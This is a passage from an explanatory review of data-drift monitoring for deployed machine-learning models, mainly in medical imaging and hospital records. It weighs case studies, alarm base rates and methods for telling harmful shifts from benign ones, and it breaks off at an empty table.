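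Sensitivity also varied between groups. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues see a risk that monitors will protect some groups better than others. Part of the difference comes from how they measured the increases. The younger group's share of patients rose from 6% to about 11%, and the older group's from 62% to about 73%. The second change was therefore 2.4 times the first in percentage points, although the 30% increase appears six times as large as the 5% increase.

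### COVID-19 in Boston

The stable average AUC in Ontario may have hidden changes in individual findings. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) found such changes when they replayed 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, from July 2019 to June 2021. Their monitor, MMC+, scores how far recent examinations differ from those of October to December 2019, combining differences in the examinations' recorded details, the image embeddings and the model's outputs. A score of 10 or more raises an alarm. They did not use pandemic data to tune this threshold.

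Each window covered 30 days and moved forward one day at a time. Merkow and colleagues took 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, as the start of the shift. On that definition, the monitor raised no alarm in the 234 earlier windows and missed 27 of the 479 later ones. The pattern of misses suggests that the first alarm came about 27 days after the declaration, when the window held almost no data from before it.

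The absence of false alarms is weak evidence. At one window a day, 234 windows go back to July 2019, so only about 40 of them fall entirely after the reference period. Each window also shares 29 days with the next. Once the alarm began, it continued until the data ended in mid-2021 unless the researchers reset the monitor with newer reference data, so the study in effect contains one shift and one alarm.

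Merkow and colleagues also checked the model's performance using labels that a language model extracted from radiologists' reports. The table shows how often the AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Windows without an alarm | Windows with an alarm | Change in AUC during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Large fall |
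| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Rise |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 91% | 39% | Slight rise |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% | Slight rise |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% | Both rises and falls |
| Fluid in the lungs | 85% | 81% | Both rises and falls |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% | Large swings throughout |

Performance was more often unusual during the alarm, but for several findings it was unusually good. Merkow and colleagues therefore call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. By mid-2020, the share of X-rays in which the beam passed from front to back had risen from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger on such images, which could plausibly explain the fall in performance for enlarged hearts.

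On the same data, p-values from MMD and from single-feature tests regularly fell below their thresholds when no substantial change had occurred. Merkow and colleagues call these false alarms, though many probably reflected real but harmless shifts. A 30-day window holds about 3,700 examinations, enough to make small differences statistically significant.

### Hospital records in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is another retrospective study, covering 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The model predicts death in hospital within two weeks, and the detector applies MMD to the model's outputs. The detector found differences between age groups and between patients from different admission sources, as well as changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests.

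The detector found no shift between men and women, or when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It also found none across the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020 when the data were split into 14-day windows. Pooling several months of data can dilute a change that lasts only a few weeks.

Subasri and colleagues compared the detected shifts with outcomes and found that the model's performance had worsened on at least one measure. After the changes in blood testing, for example, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model after alarms worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals.

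For the pandemic period, the researchers report an AUC 0.44 higher than that of a model that was never retrained. This is hard to believe, because it implies that the original model's AUC had fallen to 0.56 or less, at best barely better than chance. They also appear to have tuned the alarm threshold and sample size on the same period, so another hospital should expect a smaller benefit.

A difference between two hospitals can be easier to detect than a change within one. *AEGIS*, a framework for overseeing medical AI, includes a test on existing patient records from two hospitals. Its score, based on Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of 34 features, raised no false alarms in batches from the first hospital and flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second. The test measures only whether the hospitals differ, not whether a model does worse at the second.

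### Failing disks and computing jobs

Industrial data allow a more direct comparison between alarms and errors, because the true outcomes eventually arrive. In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025) used past records to study models that predict which hard disks will fail at the storage company Backblaze and which computing jobs will fail at Google and Alibaba. They trained a model on each period, tested it on the next, and recorded whether its error rate had changed significantly. The table shows how often a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all the inputs raised an alarm.

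| Data | Alarm rate when the error rate had changed | Alarm rate when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Backblaze disks, monthly | 9% | 20% |
| Google jobs, daily | 94% | 90% |
| Alibaba jobs, weekly | 66% | 100% (one period) |

The paper's table appears to swap the labels of its two detection rates, so these figures follow the paper's text. Whichever labels are correct, the alarms gave almost no information about errors. On all three datasets, two other versions of the test, which used fewer features or combinations of features, raised alarms more often when the error rate had not changed. The samples are small. The disk data, for example, contain only 11 pairs of consecutive months.

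Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining only after alarms preserved much of the benefit of regular retraining. On the Alibaba data, the AUC was 0.58 without retraining, 0.62 with weekly retraining, and 0.61 with retraining only after alarms from a test on the model's most important features. Retraining after these alarms required 35% of the labels. On the other two datasets, alarms were so frequent that this test saved at most 28% of the labels. The researchers did not try retraining at random times, which might have worked just as well.

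### Monitors in live use

A Mayo Clinic laboratory has run a monitor on patients' samples. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that is used to look for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. The monitor compresses each sample's measurements, reconstructs them, and raises an alert if the reconstruction error is unusually large or small. From May to November 2024, it raised 26 alerts for 874 samples.

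Staff investigated every alert. In 17 cases the patient had far more leukaemia cells than most patients in the training data, and the other nine cases involved other cancers or unusual cells. The laboratory declares a shift only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction, which never happened. The laboratory handled about seven samples per working day, so this rule can detect only drastic changes. If the share of samples with high errors rose from 3% to 20%, the laboratory would declare a shift about once in 200 working days.

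Technologists also reviewed every sample and found 13 positive samples that the network had missed, 12 of them with unusual cells. Since only nine alerts involved such cells, at least four of the missed samples probably triggered no alert. Senior staff then re-examined 84 samples with a negative final result and found one more positive, which both the network and the technologist had missed.

Another live programme at the Mayo Clinic covers 17 radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) explain in *State of the AI* that the team checks scanner settings and patient characteristics every week, partly with Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared tests. But simpler signals revealed the problems the paper describes. The number of weekly runs fell to zero for two algorithms, in one case because a change in the description of a type of scan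 had stopped the images from reaching the algorithm. A two-sample test could not have detected this, because there were no new inputs to test.

A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed to produce any output more and more often during 2024. Imaging specialists gave the first warning by reporting the failures. An annual review, helped by a chi-squared test, then traced them to a real shift in the inputs toward large images with thin slices, mostly from a new type of CT scanner. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

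### How often would an alarm point to harm?

Even a sensitive detector can raise mostly unhelpful alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose 2% of windows contain a harmful shift and 30% contain a benign one, and the detector flags 80% of each kind and 5% of the windows without a shift.

| Type of window | Number per 1,000 | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 20 | 16 |
| Benign shift | 300 | 240 |
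| No shift | 680 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 |

Only 16 of the 290 alarms, or about one in 18, point to harm. Without benign shifts, the other 980 windows would produce 49 false alarms, and 16 of 65 alarms, or about one in four, would point to harm. Eliminating false alarms would hardly help, because the 240 alarms from benign shifts would remain and only one alarm in 16 would point to harm.

A hospital that tests every week would get about 15 alarms a year, and on average fewer than one would point to harm. These figures are hypothetical, but long periods without harm do occur. In the hospital records that Nguyen and colleagues used to test D3M, for example, the model's performance hardly fell over four years.

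Base rates also matter for alerts about single patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of 2,919 head scans that used five networks to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five networks gave the same wrong answer on 138 of them.

The alerts were more useful when bleeding was more common. Among scans that the detector classified as negative, alerts could raise accuracy by 3.4% at a prevalence of 30%, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. At a prevalence of 5%, the possible gain was only 0.4%, with false alarms on 1.4% of scans. Achieving these gains would require radiologists to correct every error the alerts flag.

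### Why accuracy in the field is hard to measure

Calculating sensitivity and false-alarm rates requires a start date for the shift, which is often unknown. In the Boston data, moving the assumed start 30 days later reduces the number of missed windows from 27 to zero and creates three false alarms, although the monitor's scores stay the same. Merkow and colleagues suggest that these three alarms could count as early detections, but they came almost four weeks after the state of emergency began.

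Harmful shifts are also too rare for precise estimates of a monitor's sensitivity. The Ontario, Boston and Toronto studies all use the same pandemic as their main natural test of shift over time, and Merkow and colleagues note that hospitals seldom share records of other real shifts. If a monitor detected five out of five harmful shifts, its true sensitivity could be as low as 48%. If harmful shifts occurred in 2% of weekly windows, a hospital would need about five years to observe five such windows.

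Missing outcome labels can make a monitor look more sensitive than it is. Suppose the hospital in the base-rate example collects labels only after an alarm. It finds the 16 harmful shifts that the monitor flagged but never learns of the four that the monitor missed, so it calculates a sensitivity of 100% instead of 80%. Labelling a random sample of the windows without an alarm would help, but slowly. If the hospital checked 100 of these 710 windows, it would have a 54% chance of finding none of the four missed shifts.

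A simulation at two NHS trusts in the UK shows how little we can learn from the number of alarms without outcomes. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on old images. At one site, their monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. But they had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so the monitor was bound to flag almost a tenth of them.

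The monitor also signalled changes in how often the products reported four findings. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts, two for each of 40 findings to check for increases and decreases, would produce about four signals by chance. At the second site, the system deleted the monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them.

Hospitals may use radiologists' agreement with a model as a substitute for true outcomes, but the model can influence that agreement. Luis and colleagues asked radiologists and radiographers to accept or reject the products' results in ten sessions over three months. At the second site, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 71% to 83%. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have begun to rely on it too much, in which case the measured error rate would fall even though the model had not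 improved.

Staff also change the outcome when they act on an alarm. If a hospital switches off a model, nobody sees the errors it would have made, so a harmful shift may look harmless in the records. Researchers could hide the alarms from staff during a trial, but patients would then be exposed to any harmful shift the monitor detected.

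## Why does a real shift often leave performance unchanged?

A shift changes a model's accuracy only if it changes how often the model receives cases it gets wrong, and many shifts do not. The rotated objects in COIL-100, the slanted sixes in MNIST and the first wave of COVID-19 in Ontario all triggered alarms without a clear loss of average performance.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues express the condition as a formula. Let r(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y) be the factor by which a kind of case has become more or less common, and let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

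old accuracy − new accuracy = E_p[(r − 1) ℓ]

Cases that the model gets right have ℓ = 0 and drop out of the formula. If some of them become rarer and others more common by the same amount, accuracy stays the same, but a two-sample test responds to a change whether or not the model gets the affected cases right. Accuracy can change by at most the total variation distance, which is the share of the data that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. (Nguyen and colleagues give a limit twice as large, which is correct but can't be reached by any shift.) If that share is 30%, accuracy might fall by as much as 30 percentage points or not at all.

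On four tabular datasets, MMD separated old batches from new ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points on one dataset and fell by 2.8 to 4.4 points on the others. Nguyen and colleagues count all four shifts as benign because the drops in accuracy are below 4.8 points, but that cut-off reflects how precisely they could measure accuracy. A user with a tolerance of three points would consider two of the four harmful. In a fifth dataset, the new cases were women, fewer of whom had high incomes. This shift was more clearly benign because accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but MMD still raised an alarm for every window.

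### Changes that the model ignores

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the model's last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. The score then depends only on the first coordinate. An image with the embedding (2, 0) gets a score of 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. If a new scanner moves the embedding to (2, 5), the score is still 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2. If the scanner moves every embedding this way, a test on the embeddings will easily detect the change, but the predictions will be the same.

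Real networks allow far more such changes. If the last layer turns an embedding of 1,024 numbers into five logits, the embedding can move in at least 1,019 independent directions without changing any logit.

The same thing happens in tabular data. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives the example of a linear regression with three features, the third of which is unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model gives this feature no weight, so the feature's distribution can change in any way without affecting the predictions. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, simulated a similar case with 8,000 old and 8,000 new records. The average of one irrelevant variable moved by about 0.7 standard deviations. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two other tests flagged both this variable and another whose shift did lower accuracy.

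A model's accuracy can change even when its predictions don't, because a feature the model doesn't use may still affect the outcome. If a pneumonia model doesn't use age and its patients become older, its scores might stay the same while more of the patients have pneumonia.

Changes in two features can also cancel out within each prediction. In an example from a later version of *Explanation Shift* (2023), the outcome is the sum of two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. The features then swap ranges. Neither feature's new values overlap with its old ones, so any test on a single feature would detect the change. But the sum has the same distribution as before, and a model that has learned to add the features remains correct.

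### Changes in the mix of cases

If the model's error rate within each group of patients stays the same, the change in its overall error rate is

sum of (new share − old share) × error rate, over all groups

The changes in the groups' shares add up to zero, so if every group has the same error rate, the overall rate stays the same however much the mix changes. For example, a clinic's patients could go from 20% to 80% women with no loss of accuracy if the model is right for 90% of women and 90% of men.

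Gains can also offset losses. Suppose a hospital's model is 95% accurate on easy cases, 85% on ordinary ones and 75% on hard ones. If the mix changes from 20% easy, 60% ordinary and 20% hard to 40% easy, 20% ordinary and 40% hard, overall accuracy stays at 85% because the extra easy cases offset the extra hard ones.

A more dangerous kind of offset occurs when an easier mix hides a change in the outcomes. Singh and colleagues split the change in a model's average error into two parts:

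change in error = (effect of the new mix at the old error rates) + (effect of the new error rates)

Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of patients in group A and 30% in group B, and 40% of patients belong to group B. Its overall error rate is 15%. If group B shrinks to 20% of patients, the first part is −5 percentage points. If the error rate in group A also rises from 5% to 11.25%, the second part is +5 points, and the overall rate is still 15% even though group A's error rate has more than doubled.

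Singh and colleagues found uneven losses in real data too. A model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. In one subgroup, which made up 42% of patients at the second hospital, it lost 15.4 points. Whether a shift is benign therefore depends on which patients the errors affect as well as on the number of errors. Finding such subgroups requires outcome labels from both hospitals.

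### Differences too small to matter

A large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant, as with the bank's share of male customers. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that, given enough data, an MMD test detects any shift that makes the true MMD larger than zero, though with an unsuitable kernel it may need a huge sample.

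An effect size measures how large a difference is, separately from how much evidence there is for it. Cohen's d, one of the measures in *Metric Hub*, divides the difference between two averages by their pooled standard deviation. Suppose the average age of patients rises from 60.0 to 60.3 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Then d = 0.02. The p-value is typically about 0.65 with 1,000 patients in each sample and about 0.000008 with 100,000. If the model's error rate rises by one percentage point for every ten years of age, this shift raises the overall error rate by 0.03 points.

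*A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021) describes a null hypothesis that allows any difference up to a practical minimum, much like the tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues propose for category shares. With a minimum of one year, the rise in age would not trigger an alarm at either sample size. Such a tolerance still does not measure harm. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate could shift enormously without affecting accuracy at all.

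### Changing the embeddings but not the outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the first of these mechanisms on two public chest X-ray classifiers. The two share a network design, but one was trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers ran both on images from a third source and measured performance on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

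The last layer computes the logits z = Wh + b from a 1,024-dimensional embedding h. Adding a vector δ to the embedding leaves every logit unchanged if Wδ = 0, as with the move from (2, 0) to (2, 5). To find such a vector, the researchers took the direction in which the reference embeddings vary most and removed the part that would affect any of the model's 18 outputs. They then moved every embedding along the remaining direction by three different distances for each of the two models, which gave six cases.

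No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. MMD on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the five logits raised none. The logit result follows from the construction, since there was nothing to detect. The embedding result is more informative because the moves were not unusually large. Their MMD values fell in the upper half of the range produced by ordinary changes to the images.

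The embedding test can also miss shifts because it uses only 64 principal components of the embedding. When the researchers moved the embeddings in a direction outside those components, the test raised no alarm in any of six attempts.

Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten types of change (such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness) at three strengths each. Across both models, the embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. On unaltered images, each test had a false-alarm rate of 3% for one model and 7% for the other, so the embedding test's higher detection rate was not due to a greater tendency to raise alarms.

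For a typical image change, about 87% of the movement in the embeddings, measured by squared distance, was in directions that do not affect the five logits. The remaining 13% is far more than the 0.5% expected from movement in a random direction. The image changes therefore affected directions the models use, but most of what the embedding test could detect had no effect on the outputs. The changes also did not always make the predictions worse, since calibration improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

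### Which signals predicted harm?

An alarm rate does not show whether a signal increases with the harm. Badea and colleagues tested this by using each of nine signals to predict how much an image change would worsen the Brier score. They fitted the relation on nine types of change in one model and tested it on the tenth type in the other model. The baseline ignored the signals and predicted the average harm of the nine types used for fitting.

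Three signals, all based on the model's outputs, clearly beat the baseline. The best was the mean change in predicted probability, with less than half the baseline's error. Neither signal based on embeddings clearly beat the baseline. The ranking changed when harm meant a fall in AUC or F1 score. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

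| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Mean change in logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Mean change in embeddings | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on embeddings | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best signal for the Brier score was the worst for AUC and F1, and MMD on the embeddings went from last to first. The researchers added the AUC and F1 comparisons after the main analysis and did not test them for significance. The mean change in probabilities still tended to be larger when the AUC fell further, but it predicted the size of the fall poorly.

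The mean change in probabilities may predict the Brier score well partly because both are calculated from the same probabilities. The embedding signals did better on two additional models, where both signals beat the baseline for the Brier score, so their failure on the main models may not be general. The mean change in probabilities was again the best predictor on those two models.

### Why harm needs a stated measure

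The reversal makes sense because the Brier score depends on the level of each probability, the AUC only on how the probabilities rank the patients, and the F1 score on which side of a threshold each probability falls. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two patients with pneumonia, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two without it. The table compares two changes, using a threshold of 0.5 for the F1 score. The first halves every probability, and the second swaps the 0.6 and the 0.3.

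| | Before | Probabilities halve | Two patients swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Halving the probabilities leaves the AUC unchanged but sharply lowers the F1 score. The swap worsens all three measures, but the four probabilities are the same as before, so no test on the predictions could detect it.

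Long-running models can also keep a stable AUC while the accuracy of their predicted totals changes. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score built on 2015 data to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the number of adolescents who reported an attempt ranged from 17.5% below the predicted number in 2017 to 2.1% above it in 2021.

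In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss changed more steadily. Between 2016 and 2024, its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, while the number of cases went from 0.6% above the model's prediction to 21% below it. This change would hardly affect a programme that invites the people at highest risk, but a programme that uses the predictions to decide how many dentists to hire would plan for too many patients.

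Users therefore have to choose the measure before they can judge whether an alarm points to harm.

### When the outputs change but the embeddings hardly do

Embedding tests don't detect everything that output tests do, even though they also detect some harmless changes. The study by Badea and colleagues shows this with two additional models. These networks had learned from ordinary photographs, and the researchers trained a new last layer for each on chest X-rays. They then added the same amount to all five logits of every image, using the smallest change in the embedding that would produce that increase.

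The embedding test missed all six of these deliberate changes. The logit test detected the four larger ones, which also worsened the Brier score. The AUC could not change, because adding a constant leaves the patients in the same order. On the two main models, the embedding test detected five of the six changes and the logit test detected three.

The misses probably occurred because the changes were small compared with the normal variation in the embeddings. In the two-coordinate example, moving from (2, 0) to (1, 0) halves the score, while moving five times as far, to (2, 5), leaves it unchanged. A test that measures distance but ignores the last layer's weights will tend to detect the longer move first.

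### How far the evidence goes

The algebra behind the six unchanged-output cases holds for any model with a linear last layer. The results about predicting harm are less certain because all 30 image changes were artificial, and none reproduced a new hospital, a new patient population or a change in prevalence. Blurring an image also leaves its diagnosis the same, so the study could not include concept shift, which can do harm without changing the inputs.

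The two main models were also weaker than planned, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 against the protocol's minimum of 0.75. Badea and colleagues kept them but limited their claims to what the monitors measure and drew no conclusions about clinical use. The additional models reached 0.765 and 0.772 and also showed that embeddings can change without the outputs changing, though on the same collection of images.

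The study also included two signals from a second model trained to predict errors, based on the method of Amoukou and colleagues. Neither signal beat the baseline for the Brier score. But the second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, so this result is weak evidence of how signals from a better model would perform.

### What an embedding alarm is good for

Badea and colleagues argue that an embedding alarm can be useful even when the predictions are stable. It should prompt staff to check the scanner settings, image processing and data source. Switching the model off would require further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or a sample of labels. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends assessing the impact of new scanners, stains and software, and considering retraining only after finding the cause of a problem.

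Singh and colleagues used such a check to trace part of the readmission model's performance loss to one variable, the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After they corrected the extraction, the shift in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Retraining the model without this correction would have built the extraction error into it.

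Checks take staff time, though, and most alarms may come from benign shifts, as in the earlier base-rate example. An embedding alarm is more useful if someone can quickly compare it with a log of equipment and software changes.

A change that is harmless today may also matter later, because the model's last layer determines which directions affect the score. Suppose the hospital retrains that layer to report a new finding, and its weights change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 0.5. The embeddings (2, 0) and (2, 5) both scored 2 before, but now they score 2 and 4.5.

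## Can harmful shifts be told apart from benign ones?

A monitor can separate harmful shifts from benign ones only if it assumes something about where the model makes errors or has some labels from deployment. The size of a shift is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied a model that predicts income in California to other places. The average inputs changed by a similar amount in Washington DC and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

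In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well detectors can tell harmful shifts from benign ones without labels. They compared their own detector, CALD, which retrains part of a model to contradict its predictions, with 15 others on seven harmful and seven benign shifts. They used batches of 128 cases and set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate. CALD ran on two models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL. The table shows average results for some of the detectors.

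| Detector | Harmful shifts: batches with an alarm | Benign shifts: batches without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Maximum probability | 95% | 45% |
| Test on the model's probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD on TabICL has the best combination, but its lead over maximum probability comes from a single dataset, the income data in which accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Maximum probability always raised an alarm on that dataset, while CALD never did. On the other six benign shifts, both raised an alarm about half the time. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate, though a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

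### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model, called an error estimator, to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on each input. This can be easier than predicting the outcome, because the estimator only has to recognise the kinds of case that the deployed model handles badly. The method has four steps:

1. Train the estimator on labelled cases that the deployed model did not learn from.
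2. On other labelled reference cases, choose a threshold for what counts as a high true error and another for the estimated error at which to flag a case. Consider only pairs of thresholds for which less than 20% of the flagged cases have low errors. Among these, keep the pair that flags the largest share of high-error cases.
3. In deployment, track the share of cases that the estimator flags, using a confidence sequence to get a lower bound that is valid at all times.
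4. Subtract the share of reference cases that the estimator flagged by mistake. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the reference share of high-error cases by more than a tolerance, after allowing for sampling error.

Suppose 20% of reference cases have high errors. The estimator correctly flags 13% of all reference cases and mistakenly flags another 2%. In deployment, it flags 25% of cases. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, at least 23% of the new cases have high errors, which is more than the original 20%, so the shift is harmful.

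This version is insensitive because it counts every high-error case in the reference data but only the flagged ones in deployment. If the flagged share rose from 15% to 18%, the lower bound would be 16%, which is below the reference total of 20%, so there would be no alarm. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use a second version in their main experiments, which compares the 16% with the 13% of reference cases that the estimator flagged correctly. Since the method subtracts the same 2% of mistakes on both sides, this is equivalent to testing whether the flagged share has risen above 15%. The second version can raise an alarm even if the total share of high errors is still 20%, because the estimator may be flagging more of them.

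### When mistaken flags become more common

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that mistaken flags do not make up a larger share of cases in deployment than in the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held only about half the time in their experiments, although the excess was often below one percentage point. Mistaken flags increase whenever the flagged kinds of case become more common, so they are too optimistic in arguing that a large increase would require a shift aimed specifically at cases with low true errors and high estimated ones. For example, if the flagged share doubles from 15% to 30% and the estimator stays as accurate, mistaken flags double from 2% to 4% of all cases. The assumption then fails, but the alarm is still right because correct flags have doubled too.

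Concept shift can break the assumption and cause a false alarm. Suppose the estimator flags patients with old lung scars, in whom the deployed model often wrongly reports pneumonia. The hospital then changes its definition of pneumonia so that most of these predictions count as correct. Meanwhile, scarred patients become more common, and the flagged share of all cases rises from 15% to 25%. If high errors now make up only 5 of those 25 percentage points, mistaken flags have grown from 2% to 20% of cases. The method's lower bound on the share of cases with high errors is 23%. Even if the estimator still misses another 7%, the true share is 12%, so the model has improved.

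A harmful concept shift can also go undetected. If the new definition makes the model wrong about patients without scars, but the patients stay the same, the estimator still flags 15% of them. Even if the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists this kind of blind spot for all methods that replace true outcomes with a second model's output, because what that model learned can also become outdated.

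In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models*, Zhang and colleagues describe a later method with a weaker assumption. Mistaken flags may become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of high-error cases that the monitor misses. In the original example, the estimator misses 7%, so mistaken flags could rise from 2% to 9% without invalidating the first version's bound. Checking whether the increase stays within this limit still requires the new outcomes.

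### How well do error estimators work?

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. They simulated shifts in four tabular datasets by removing certain cases from the training data, such as most of those with high values of one feature, and gradually putting them back in deployment. They also used US census data, training an income model for each state on 2014 data and applying it to other states and years.

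| Data | Method | Sensitivity to harmful shifts | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts | Share of flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| Simulated shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| US census | Share of flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

The estimators did not have to be accurate. On the simulated shifts, they explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

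In the simulated tests, each method has its own criterion for harm, and an alarm counts as false if the same test would not have raised one using the true errors. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the criterion based on high errors but only 1,218 by the one based on average error, so the simpler method, which uses average error, had many more harmless shifts on which it could raise a false alarm. If the averages in the table applied to all the shifts together, the high-error method would have raised alarms on about 7% of the shifts it counts as harmless, and the simpler method on about 9%. Most of the gap between 11% and 41% would then come from the different definitions of harm.

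In the census tests, any rise in the model's error counted as harmful, however small. The 1.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the error rose. If almost every move to another state raised the error, even random alarms would rarely be false.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, which detects shift from disagreement between models. On the largest samples, 4% of their method's alarms were false, compared with 60% of Detectron's, though Detectron was more sensitive (98% against 74%). However, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on 100 unshifted cases. Its threshold should keep that rate near 5%, so something probably went wrong in the setup, and the comparison is weak evidence against Detectron.

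### Separating population changes from data faults

The same shift in recorded inputs can have very different effects depending on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in how a system records that population.

Suppose a music service predicts that customers will cancel if their recorded listening time is zero. In the reference data, 80% of customers listen, and 10% of them cancel. The other 20% do not listen, and 70% of them cancel. The model's accuracy is 86%. The share of customers with no recorded listening then rises from 20% to 50%. If these customers really stopped listening, and each group cancels at the same rate as before, accuracy is

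0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

But the system may instead have failed to match some active customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The model then wrongly expects most of these customers to cancel, and its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62

Importance weighting treats every shift as a population change. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and copies the old outcome, as if only the way cases are recorded had changed. Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real music-streaming data with simulated shifts. The table shows each method's average error in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points.

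| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Records fail to match | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Counterfactual model testing instead reproduces both causes on labelled reference data:

1. Use the system's own logs to identify faults, such as failed matches, outdated records or a new software version.
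2. Introduce the same faults into the reference cases at the rate seen in deployment.
3. Weight the reference cases so that the variables unaffected by the faults have the same distribution as in the new data.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

In the example, suppose the logs show that 20% of matches fail. If half of all customers have recorded listening, then 62.5% must really be listening, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The estimated accuracy is then 72.5%. It would be 82.5% without the fault, so repairing the fault would raise accuracy by ten points. The other 3.5 points of the fall from 86% come from the population change, which repairing the records would not fix.

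Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. All the data contained real differences between populations or periods, and the researchers added simulated faults. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Counterfactual testing |
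|---|---|---|---|---|
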